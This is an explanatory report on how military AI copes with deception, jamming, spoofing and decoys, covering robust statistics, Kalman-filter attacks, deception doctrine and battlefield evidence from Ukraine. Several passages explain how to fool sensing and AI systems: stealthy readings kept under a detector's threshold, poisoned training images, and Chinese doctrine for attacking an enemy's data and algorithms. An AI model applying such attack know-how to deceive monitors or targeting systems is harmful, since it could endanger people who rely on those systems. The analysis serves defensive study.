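# AI in Contested Environments: Coping with Deception, Degraded Sensing and Corrupted Data

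## How does deception differ from noise?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer drones, combine data from many sensors, pick out vehicles in imagery and suggest courses of action to commanders. In war, these systems often work in contested environments, where an opponent deliberately interferes with the data they receive. The opponent may jam their radio links, broadcast false navigation signals, set out dummy tanks or plant false reports. Every sensor produces errors, and scientists have used averaging to reduce them for two centuries. Errors introduced by an opponent are harder to handle because the opponent chooses them with the system's purpose in mind.

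### From signal to decision

A small reconnaissance drone flies ahead of a convoy to judge whether the road past a farm compound is safe. It senses with a satellite-navigation receiver, a camera, a radio receiver and motion sensors. It estimates where it is and where the things around it are, usually by combining data from several sensors, which is called sensor fusion. It recognises what those things are, then decides whether to fly on, look again, report the road clear or go home.

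Jamming and spoofing both attack the sensing step. A jammer transmits enough radio energy to leave the receiver with nothing usable. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) describes jamming on the link between a drone and its controller as lowering the ratio of signal to interference and noise. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the sensor accepts as genuine, so a spoofed drone gets a reading that looks normal, while a jammed drone gets no reading. *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a test of language models that control simulated drones, also lists subtler variants: a gradual shift in the barometer's altitude, a small bias in the motion sensors, and radar returns from targets that do not exist.

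False readings then cause errors in the estimate. If the drone calculates the compound's position relative to its own, and its own is wrong by 300 metres, the compound's position on the map will be wrong by 300 metres too. At the recognition step, the opponent can use decoys, which are objects or emissions that imitate something of value, or visual patterns that make a recognition model miss objects in view. The model can also fail at this step because someone altered its training images long before the flight. At the decision step, a forged mission update can reorder the route or loosen a no-fly boundary even when every sensor works perfectly. Lost communications do the most harm at this step, since a drone without a link cannot ask its operator, receive a correction or check its data against another drone's.

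Jacob Simpson's *Operations in Deception* (2020), published on the Australian defence website The Forge, describes a planned military "sensing grid" in which one learned model feeds the next. The models turn raw data into a fused picture, then a predicted enemy move, then a recommendation. An inaccuracy in one phase carries into every later phase, so errors accumulate.

### Why more readings cure noise and leave bias

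In engineering terms, the state is the set of facts about the world that the system needs, such as its own position or what the compound contains. An observation is what a sensor or report delivers, and it may be incomplete or false. The belief is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible states after its observations. An observation model gives the probability of each observation in each possible state.

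MIT's *Partially observable MDPs* (2026), a course lecture, illustrates the scheme with a tiger behind one of two doors. A listener hears the roar from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If the listener starts at even odds, hearing one roar on the left raises the belief that the tiger is there to 85 per cent, and a second raises it to 97. The listener's mistakes are noise, meaning random error that does not depend on what the listener is trying to do. If the tiger could throw its voice, it could deceive the listener, and the 85 per cent figure would no longer apply.

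Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the drone's rangefinder has a typical error of 10 metres. The average of *n* independent readings has a typical error of 10/√*n* metres, so 100 readings reduce the error to 1 metre and 10,000 readings reduce it to 10 centimetres. If an opponent adds 30 metres to every reading, averaging still shrinks the noise but leaves the 30 metres in place. After 10,000 readings, the system's estimate is off by about 30 metres, with an apparent precision of 10 centimetres.

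An opponent who controls only some of the readings still does harm that more data cannot undo. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, considers an adversary who inspects all the readings and then replaces a fraction η of them at will. A single replaced reading can shift the ordinary average as far as the adversary likes. The median, the middle reading when all are in order, is much more resistant, with an error at most of the order of 1/√*n* + η, in units of the noise's typical size. The first term vanishes as readings accumulate, but the second, which Kamath calls the cost of contamination, remains. For the rangefinder, an opponent who replaces the lowest tenth of a very large set of readings with enormous ones pushes the median up to what was the 60th percentile, about 2.5 metres too far.

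No cleverer formula removes this floor. For bell-shaped noise, any estimator must keep an error proportional to the corrupted fraction, according to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), and this holds even against a weaker adversary who cannot look at the honest readings first. The data also lose value in a second way. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) proves that estimating from *N* readings of which an adversary corrupts *k* is at least as hard as estimating from only *N* − 2*k* clean ones. Roughly, the adversary can draw each forged reading from a rival version of the truth, so that it cancels an honest one, and each forgery costs two readings. (How many lying sensors a system can survive is a question with its own theorems.)

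Bias can occur without an opponent. A badly calibrated altimeter is biased, and a storm can push all of a drone's sensors off together. But unlike a faulty altimeter or a storm, an opponent may respond to a correction by causing a different error.

### The quiet compound

Suppose the compound by the road is either dormant or an ambush site, and the drone starts with even odds. The drone listens for radio traffic. A dormant site gives a quiet reading with probability 0.9, while an ambush site, where people have to coordinate, gives one with probability 0.6. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, one quiet reading multiplies the odds in favour of "dormant" by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Three independent quiet readings multiply the odds by 1.5³ = 3.375, raising the probability of "dormant" from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent.

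Suppose the ambushers know about the drone and keep radio discipline, so that their site is also quiet with probability 0.9. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so no number of quiet readings changes the odds, and the right belief is still 50 per cent. A system that still uses 0.6 for that probability goes to 77 per cent after three quiet readings and 98 per cent after ten. Its sensor works and its arithmetic is correct, but its belief is wrong because 0.6 doesn't describe how these ambushers behave.

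A system does not need to know which kind of ambusher it faces. Suppose it considers two kinds equally likely: a careless ambusher, which produces a quiet reading with probability 0.6, and an imitator, which does so with probability 0.9. Three quiet readings then bring the belief in "dormant" to 61 per cent. Further quiet readings add less and less, and can never raise it past two thirds, because they rule out only the careless ambusher. This works only if the system treats imitation as one choice that affects every reading. If it averages 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.75 and treats the readings as independent, its confidence again rises toward certainty.

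Against an opponent, the observation model includes the opponent's strategy. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game. An attacker moves across a map towards one of two goals, and a defender, who does not know which, must commit resources to one of them at every step. The defender updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule, where the likelihood is the probability that an attacker with a given goal would make the observed move. At the solution, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, the attacker bluffs by mixing direct and roundabout routes. If the map allows it, this mixture keeps the defender's belief in each goal at exactly 50 per cent for part of the journey.

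A wrong model of the opponent hurts a defender only where the opponent can exploit it. In one example on a small, ten-by-ten grid, a defender who allowed for deception placed an average of 11.4 units of resources on the true goal, slightly more than the 11 placed by a defender who assumed that attackers favour short paths. On maps without obstacles, the two defenders did equally well.

### Threat models

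Whether the drone should use 0.6 or 0.9 depends on what the ambushers know and can do. A threat model is an explicit description of what the adversary knows, can change and wants. At the compound, the ambushers might know that the drone listens for radio traffic, be able to silence their radios but not hide the heat of their engines, and want the convoy to keep coming. Under that model, the quiet radio readings are useless, but a thermal camera would still help.

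NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Among these goals, it distinguishes availability breakdown, where the system stops giving timely and reliable service, from integrity violation, where the system keeps working but produces what the attacker wants. Jamming and spoofing differ in much the same way. The attacker's knowledge matters because an attacker with full access to a model can tailor an input to it. Ferrag and colleagues describe an attacker by capability level, from an opportunist to an insider with access to the supply chain, and by the interfaces the attacker can reach and a set of goals.

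A claim that a defence works applies only to the adversaries covered by its threat model. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions. NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that most defences are adopted because they appear to work in practice.

### Confused, or certain and wrong

Military writers have long separated two aims of deception. Posey and Zesinger's *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2025) traces the distinction to Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, whose essay on the subject appears in a Naval Postgraduate School volume (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980). Ambiguity-increasing (A-type) deception gives the victim several plausible stories, so that he delays or spreads his forces thin. Ambiguity-decreasing (M-type, for "misleading") deception makes him "especially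 certain and very wrong", in the words of the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019).

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) defines two kinds of deception by their effect on an observer's beliefs. Ambiguity is behaviour that keeps all the possible goals equally likely in the observer's eyes. Exaggeration, at its most complete, drives the observer's probability for the true goal to zero and for a decoy goal to one. The difference matters for a machine because a system can detect when its belief is spread evenly over the possibilities and report that it does not know. When its belief is concentrated on a false state, the system cannot distinguish it from knowledge, and a rule such as "ask a human when confidence is low" never fires.

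Operation Bolo, an American ambush over North Vietnam in 1967, was a deception of the misleading kind. Posey and Zesinger recount how F-4 fighters imitated the radio chatter of the less agile F-105 bombers and carried the bombers' electronic countermeasure pods. The North Vietnamese sent up MiG-21s, expecting to meet the bombers, and lost seven aircraft while the Americans lost none. The imitation worked because the North Vietnamese had for months been able to identify aircraft types correctly from these signals.

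This kind of deception is harder to plan, according to the U.S. Army manual, because the planner has to know how the enemy collects and weighs information. Sustaining a belief the victim already holds is also easier than installing a new one. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion, because a victim who is already 90 per cent sure needs little further evidence to act. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, applied experimental psychology to deception and concluded that the deceiver has a clear advantage.

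Deception can be disguised as noise. Before three German warships broke out of Brest in February 1942, the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on atmospheric conditions. When the ships sailed, jamming that should have raised the alarm looked like the usual interference. The manual recommends using more independent channels as a remedy. It states that extra channels make deception harder, but that each one the deceiver manipulates makes the false story more convincing.

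### Detecting, recovering and acting

A system under deception can succeed or fail separately at detecting that something is false, recovering the truth, and acting safely without knowing the truth. A drone may detect that two navigation signals conflict but still be unable to determine its position. At the compound, a perfect imitator prevents both detection and recovery as long as radio is the only sensor, but the convoy can still take another road.

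With payoffs adapted from MIT's tiger problem, safe passage is worth 10, an ambush −100 and another look −1. Going ahead is then better than looking again only if the belief in "dormant" exceeds 90 per cent. The system that still uses 0.6 passes that threshold after six quiet readings and sends the convoy through, with an average result of −45 if the ambushers are imitating. In the system that gives imitation an even chance, the belief stays below two thirds, so it never sends the convoy on the basis of radio silence alone.

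Ferrag and colleagues tested whether language models that detect an attack can also diagnose it and respond safely. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Each model faced the same 100 simulated missions under attack. It had three turns to raise an alert and five to take a safe action such as hovering, landing or returning home. It also had to diagnose the attack by naming the underlying weakness, which is a step towards recovering the truth but falls well short of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex detected every attack, but named the weakness correctly in only 47.5 per cent of cases and took a safe action in 33 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite correctly diagnosed only 9 per cent of the attacks but acted safely in 88 per cent of the missions. Every mission contained an attack, so the detection scores are little guide to false alarms.

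## What has real fighting shown, and does AI favour the side that hides or the side that searches?

Most public evidence on military AI under deliberate interference comes from the war in Ukraine, and most of it concerns jamming. There is less evidence on deception, which matters because strategists disagree about whether AI will do more for armies that hide or armies that search.

### From the radio link to the onboard camera

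By 2023, small first-person-view (FPV) drones had become the main weapon that both sides used against vehicles. A pilot wearing goggles sees through the drone's camera and steers it into the target by radio. The radio link has to last until impact, so both armies set out to break it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. The link therefore tends to fail during the final approach. It can also fail there without jamming, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

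Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border to reach targets deep inside Russia. Developers turned to onboard vision because a camera needs neither a radio link nor a satellite, and small, cheap computers can now run recognition software on the drone itself.

What the software does depends on when the link breaks. An ordinary FPV drone that loses its pilot either drops or flies straight on, as Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024) explains. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed zone. Once the pilot sees a target and marks it on the screen, the software follows it from one video frame to the next and steers towards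 it, with or without a link. It will probably hit a tank somewhere, though not necessarily at a weak point. Some long-range drones use vision to navigate, comparing the ground below with stored satellite images and terrain data to work out where they are. (Recognising forged satellite signals is a harder problem, with methods of its own.)

CSIS also describes a 2024 mission by the V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft from the American company Shield AI, whose software combines camera, motion-sensor and satellite data. After a range test against seven jammers, Ukrainian forces flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and radioed back the coordinates for a rocket strike. This evidence comes from combat, but it covers only one success and is based on discussions with the company, whose engineers helped in the field. The radio report also means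 that at least some of the aircraft's communications still worked.

Jamming has not made satellite guidance useless either. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. The researchers it cites attribute the improvement to modernised satellite equipment.

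People still choose the targets. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports Ukraine's stated position that a human must make any decision to strike. Russia's Tyuvik drones likewise home in on targets that operators have picked, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Hromadske, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that the makers of one Ukrainian interceptor automated 95 per cent of its task, but an operator must still select the incoming drone and order the attack.

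Lock-on changes when the pilot's choice of target becomes final. After locking on, a VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, but cannot take back a mistake once the link is lost. The software may also refine the choice. One Ukrainian pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that after the pilot marks a point from two or three kilometres out, the system, trained on images of cars and motorcycles, adjusts the aim to the vehicle. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* wanted operators to guide a drone to the target area before it starts searching alone, because an error on a 200-kilometre independent flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

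### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme that supports defence start-ups, told Reuters that most FPV drone units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80 per cent. A later Reuters story, carried by The Christian Science Monitor, called him only "a Ukrainian official".

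A CSIS study from March 2025 then presented similar numbers as already achieved, stating that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. The study says that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, but some of the companies CSIS interviewed sell guidance systems. By April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* was citing the same numbers as proof that the effect of AI was already measurable, although none of these sources reports a measurement.

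The size of the improvement also depends on the starting success rate. CSIS says guided strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent. But it puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent, and a rise from there to 70 or 80 per cent would make their strikes 1.4 to 2.7 times more likely to succeed.

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept a more careful count during six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team whose pilots steered by hand. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or interference. Anyone comparing hit rates therefore has to know whether they are based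 on drones launched or missions requested.

Jajcay's figures also give a rough check on Makarchuk's forecast. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his team's sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least another 3. If onboard guidance had saved all of these sorties and each had hit its target, the team's success rate would have been about 80 per cent. Makarchuk's number is therefore not absurd, but for this team it would have been close to the maximum, because lock-on helps only if the pilot sees the target before the link fails. It cannot help a drone that has a dead battery or cannot take off in fog.

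Official results since then are inconclusive. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Without the number of launches, this count cannot show that guided drones hit more often, because flying ten times as many at the same hit rate would produce the same increase.

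The ministry also ran its first large test of these systems under a single scenario. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed. A pass is weak evidence of a high hit rate, because a drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. One that hits 80 per cent of the time passes about nine times in ten. The ministry's account mentions neither jamming nor decoys, so the test shows that several products can finish an attack without a pilot, but not how they cope with an opponent.

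### Two demonstrations in 2026

A Swedish trial went further and let the software choose the target. Scaleout Systems, a start-up that receives funding from a NATO innovation programme, put its recognition software on a low-cost drone from BAE Systems Bofors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds, and all the computing happened on board.

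*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) notes that the drone worked within limits that humans had set in advance, including a map that a human had drawn. A pilot stood by to take over. The drone completed the mission without needing communication, which supports Scaleout's claim that it could cope with jamming, but Tom's Hardware reports no attempt to jam it.

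Scaleout tested a lost connection separately on the ground. Its engineers degraded and then cut the link to a computer in an Uppsala laboratory. The computer kept recognising objects at full speed, stored its detections and sent them when the connection returned. Neither exercise involved combat, and Tom's Hardware does not mention any decoys among the vehicles the drone ranked.

In the American test, the drones had a different task, which was to avoid threats that can be detected by their radio or radar emissions. L3Harris (2026), a defence company, announced in July that it had completed a first flight test with Shield AI. L3Harris's DiSCO software collects and analyses such emissions, and Shield AI's Hivemind flies the aircraft. The companies report that the drones detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats on a live test range without human help. The leading aircraft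 also rerouted the drones behind it through a safe zone, according to Unmanned Airspace's *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first DiSCO flight test*.

Five months earlier, the same combination had run only in simulation. *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes several drones feeding a shared picture of the electromagnetic environment while another aircraft relays their communications. Moving to a real flight is engineering progress. But the system plans routes around the transmitters it detects, and a wartime opponent could keep its transmitters off or set up false ones. The companies' announcements don't show how the system would perform under those conditions.

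### What decoys have done

A drone that has locked onto a dummy howitzer will fly into it, however well the drone resists jamming. In what may be an example, Russian sources released footage of a strike drone hitting a decoy of an M777, an American-made howitzer, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group. Earlier decoys were inflatable or wooden, but newer ones may sit on robotic platforms and have solar-powered barrel heaters and smoke launchers that imitate firing. The institute concludes that decoys still cannot be recognised fully automatically and that human judgement remains decisive.

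CSIS is more optimistic in places. According to its study's summary, AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Later, the study describes camouflage and dummy equipment that fool both algorithms and human operators, and engineers who have to keep retraining their models as the enemy's methods change. Both descriptions may be true, but of different decoys in different months. The study gives no error rate for either people or software.

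Decoys also work against air defences. The share of Russian drones reaching their targets rose from 5 to around 15 per cent from one quarter to the next, according to Ukrainian air force figures reported by United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. One explanation is that Russia was launching large groups of drones at once, and some of the drones may have been decoys. The drones had also started to fly higher, where they were harder to shoot down, so the figures cannot show how much of the increase was due to decoys.

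*To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Peter Singer and Tye Graham, Defense One, 2025) describes a Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training ground. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, appeared to destroy the Red side's artillery, but Red's commander had filled the range with decoy guns and imitation signatures of units and troops. Blue's shots at the decoys revealed its own firing positions, and it had lost more than half of its fire units by the time exercise control called a halt. However, this was only an exercise, and the explanation for the result comes from the winning commander.

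All of this evidence is biased towards deceptions that worked, because a drone strike on a dummy produces a video, while there is usually no record of a dummy that the enemy recognised and ignored. A fair measure would need to count how many decoys were set out, how many were attacked and how many real vehicles survived as a result. None of these accounts gives all three figures.

### The case for the hider

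The best-known argument that AI will favour deception comes from *Military Deception*, by the RAND Corporation researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019). They were responding to repeated predictions that better sensors would soon make everything on a battlefield visible. Their argument begins with the deceiver's advantage in information. He knows the truth and can collect unlimited data on his own forces, so he can model in detail how they look to a sensor. The searcher has to model the same forces from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data.

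Machine learning could help the side that hides. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces fakes while another tries to identify them, and each improves in response to the other. The technique is known for producing photographs of people who do not exist, but Geist and Blumenthal argue that it could also produce convincing sensor signatures of military targets, or scenes that make no sense to a human or a machine. Automated planners, which they call "fog of war machines", would arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment to match.

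They argue that the fakes would be hard to detect because a detector has to learn what the real thing looks like. A careful opponent would limit the searcher's chances to collect genuine examples, and might add artificial traces to his own genuine signals. More sensors would not necessarily help, because software that follows many targets through many sources has to rely on approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers even with good data. A deceiver who understood the approximations could deliberately trigger those errors.

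Geist and Blumenthal also ask why deception does not already dominate war if it is so advantageous. They answer that armies have planned it haphazardly, that it draws resources away from fighting, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. Automation might improve the planning, but someone would still have to pay for the decoys and put them in place. They expect deception to make both attackers and defenders less sure of the balance between them, and therefore more nervous, without consistently favouring either.

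### The case for the searcher

The opposing view is that sensors are now so cheap and numerous that forces cannot evade them. A force might fool one satellite on a known orbit, but it must at the same time fool the drones overhead and the microphones along the front, and keep its soldiers' intercepted messages from exposing it. Software can now go through the resulting data faster than any staff of analysts.

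Ukraine has built parts of such a network. The Decoder describes Zvook, a system of listening stations that recognises drones by sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them within 12 seconds. Each station costs around $500, and the network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres. CSIS gives its false alarm rate as 1.6 per cent. Another system, Griselda, extracts intelligence from intercepted Russian communications and group chats. A unit hiding from both systems would have to limit the noise its machines make and the messages its soldiers send.

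Supporters of this view can point to how armies now behave. Drones cause 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the front-line zone, according to CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, which also reports that Ukrainian strikes have forced Russia to disperse its troops. Forces News, a British military outlet, quotes an expert who says that Ukraine cannot concentrate its forces either, because of Russian precision strikes. Armies would presumably still assemble brigades if they could reliably hide them. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu describes how the fusion of unmanned systems, combat data and human command has made the process of finding and striking a target faster than ever before.

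### Chinese plans for fighting an enemy's AI

Singer and Graham describe a May 2025 article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, that recommends attacking the data, algorithms and computing power behind an enemy's AI all at once. Attacks on data include planting false records and altering a vehicle's visual, heat and radar signature so that it resembles another vehicle. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power either physically strike data centres and links or flood the area with electromagnetic noise that the enemy's computers then have to process.

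The Chinese army is preparing to search as well as to hide. Defense One cites a 2024 Chinese study on underwater vehicles that detect and ignore acoustic decoys, and 2023 drills in which drone pilots had to tell real targets from fake ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds Chinese interest in AI-enabled sensing, especially at sea and in space, and advises the United States to respond by investing in deception and ways to counter sensors.

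*PLA Daily* has also warned Chinese commanders against depending on their own AI. In April 2025 it proposed putting deception into simulations and war games, so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad AI advice. These writings are limited evidence on whether AI favours hiding or searching, because they mainly show what Chinese officers expect and train for, and the only result among them is from the exercise at Zhurihe. But they do suggest that the people planning for such a war do not believe that either the hiding or the searching side has won.

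### Both cases against the record

In Ukraine, large concentrations of troops and vehicles have become very hard to hide near the front, which is an important advantage for the side that searches. It is less clear how much AI has contributed to this. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Most of the searching and striking in that period relied on cheap cameras and human pilots. AI guidance has since spread, and Ukrainian units were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems by September 2026, but forces had already dispersed before it did.

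AI has contributed just as little to the hider's successes. Geist and Blumenthal imagined algorithms designing false signatures and planning whole deceptions, but the decoys that the Snake Island Institute describes rely on heaters, smoke and moving platforms. These decoys show that deception still works against modern sensors, which supports part of Geist and Blumenthal's argument, but they do not test the claim that machine learning will give the deceiver a growing advantage.

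Years of fighting in Ukraine have produced large quantities of footage of real enemy equipment, which undercuts their assumption that an opponent would deny the searcher genuine examples. CSIS describes companies training small models on this footage and updating them quickly. It also warns that countries without such data will have to prepare well in advance. The hider's information advantage is therefore probably greatest in the first weeks of a war, before the searcher has seen much real enemy equipment, and shrinks as the fighting goes on.

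The two sides of the dispute are also partly discussing different tasks. More sensors make an object harder to conceal, while decoys make it harder to identify. Suppose a drone unit finds what look like five howitzers, four of them dummies, and cannot tell which is real. It can attack all five. CSIS's interviewees estimated that guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. At Jajcay's figure of about $500 a sortie, attacking all five would then cost between $2,500 and $5,000, plus the price of the guidance, instead of at least $20,000. Better guidance would therefore help the searcher even if recognition did not improve.

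Striking all five objects is impractical when weapons are expensive or scarce, and unacceptable when one of the objects might be a civilian vehicle. In those cases the searcher has to know which object is real, and the public evidence for AI is weakest on that task. On the record so far, AI has helped the searcher more than the hider, mainly by getting drones through the last kilometre of jamming to targets that people had already chosen.

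## How can a system find the truth when some of its sensors lie?

A drone that loses its satellite signal can fall back on its camera. If the receiver and the camera both work but give different positions, the drone's software has to decide how far to rely on each. Sensor fusion combines sensors because each has gaps that another can fill. Motion sensors react at once but drift within minutes, while satellite navigation does not drift but depends on a faint signal from orbit. Ordinary fusion software treats the remaining errors as noise. Control engineers have also studied a harsher case, in which an opponent knows how the software works and can make some of the sensors report anything.

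### Means, medians and trimming

Suppose five rangefinders measure the same distance and report 10, 11, 9, 10 and 100 metres. The mean is 28 metres, far from every reading, but the median is 10. An opponent who controls two of the five sensors can push the median no further than the highest or lowest reading from the other three, but one who controls three can set it to any value.

A trimmed mean uses more of the intact readings than the median does. The software drops the *q* highest and *q* lowest readings, where *q* is the number of sensors the opponent may control, and averages the rest. With *q* = 1, the five rangefinders give about 10.3 metres. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for identical sensors measuring a fixed quantity, no estimator makes the worst-case probability of a large error fall faster as readings accumulate than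 a trimmed mean of each sensor's average over time. The proof allows the corrupted sensors to coordinate, whereas classical robust statistics usually assumes that bad data points are independent.

More data can overcome corruption if the opponent has to keep the same sensors throughout, as Ren and colleagues assume. Each intact sensor's average then approaches the true value, and the error of the trimmed mean shrinks towards zero. Ren and colleagues warn that if the opponent can switch between sensors, estimators of this kind may stop working or produce arbitrarily large errors. In the problem that Kamath describes, an adversary may replace any tenth of the readings, and some error remains however much data is collected.

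### Predict, compare, correct

A drone's sensors rarely all measure the same thing, and the drone moves between readings. The standard tool for handling this is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the drone's state and updates it in three steps. Suppose the filter places a drone at the 100-metre mark of a straight road, flying at 20 metres per second. It predicts that the drone will be at 120 metres one second later, with a typical error of 3 metres. It then compares this prediction with a reading of 125 metres from a position sensor, which has a typical error of 4 metres. The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction, here 5 metres.

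Finally, the filter corrects the prediction by a fraction of the residual:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × residual, where *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

*P* and *R* are the squares of the typical errors of the prediction and the sensor. Here *K* is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so the estimate becomes 121.8 metres. The estimate would move further towards the sensor's reading if the sensor were more precise, and less far if the prediction were more certain. With several sensors, the same calculation weights each one according to its stated precision.

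The residual also helps detect false readings. If the model is right and nobody is interfering, residuals in this example have a typical size of 5 metres, the square root of 9 + 16. A common rule rejects any reading whose residual is more than three times the typical size, which here is 15 metres. Noise alone produces a residual that large about once in 370 readings. A false reading of 220 metres produces a residual of 100 metres, so the rule rejects it and the estimate is unaffected.

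An opponent who knows the limit can stay inside it. If every false reading is just under 15 metres ahead of the prediction, each one passes the test and pulls the estimate forward by about 5.4 metres. After ten seconds, the estimate is 54 metres off, and no alarm has sounded. Averaging the residuals over a longer period would reveal this attack because these residuals, unlike noise, never change sign, but the opponent could respond by pulling the estimate more gently. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) defines a stealthy attack as one whose effect stays within the detector's tolerance.

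Adding sensors to the filter does not necessarily help. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of hardware weaknesses in sensors, describes attacks on the one sensor that dominates the fused result. In one study of a self-driving car that combined satellite navigation, laser ranging (lidar) and motion sensors, the satellite receiver dominated whenever readings from the other two were very uncertain. At those moments, false satellite signals alone could control the estimate. The filter was working as designed, since it gives the most weight to the sensor with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

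### How many corrupted sensors can a system survive?

The main theorem on this question concerns observable systems, whose state can be determined from their sensor readings over time if there is no noise or tampering. For example, a series of position readings is enough to determine both position and speed, but speed readings alone can't determine position because they fit any starting point.

In a linear system, each number that describes the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers that describe the present one, and each reading is a weighted sum too. Engineers write this as

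*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

where *x* is the state, *y* the list of readings and *a* whatever the opponent adds. The entries of *a* are zero for every intact sensor and can be anything for the *k* corrupted ones. The theorem states that software can recover the state exactly, whichever *k* sensors the opponent has corrupted, if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2*k* sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call this property sparse observability.

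Counting intact sensors can therefore be misleading. Suppose a drone has two position sensors and three speed sensors, and the opponent corrupts one of the five. Four of the five sensors are still intact, but if one position sensor puts the drone 300 metres further along the road than the other, all three speed readings are consistent with both positions, and nothing in the data shows which is right. The system fails the condition for *k* = 1 because removing the two position sensors would leave the position unobservable. A third position sensor solves the problem, because at least one would remain if any two sensors were removed.

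A short proof shows that the condition is necessary. If it fails, there is a set of 2*k* sensors without which the system is not observable, so two different states, A and B, produce identical readings at all the other sensors. If *k* of those 2*k* sensors deliver the readings that belong to A and the other *k* deliver those that belong to B, then either the state is A and the opponent has corrupted the second group, or the state is B and the opponent has corrupted the first. Both explanations fit the data and need only *k* corrupted sensors, so no software can determine which is true.

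The converse follows from similar reasoning. If two states could each explain the data with *k* corrupted sensors, they would produce identical readings on all but at most 2*k* sensors. If the system is observable from the remaining sensors, the two states must be the same, so only one state fits the data.

If the opponent controls half of the sensors or more, removing 2*k* of them leaves none, and recovery is impossible no matter how good the sensors are. A system with five sensors can survive at most two corrupted ones, and only if the whole state can be determined from any one sensor. This limit applies to methods that return a single estimate. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) instead considers methods that return a set of possible states. In the example with two position sensors, the set would contain both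 positions, and the drone could look for a route that is safe from either.

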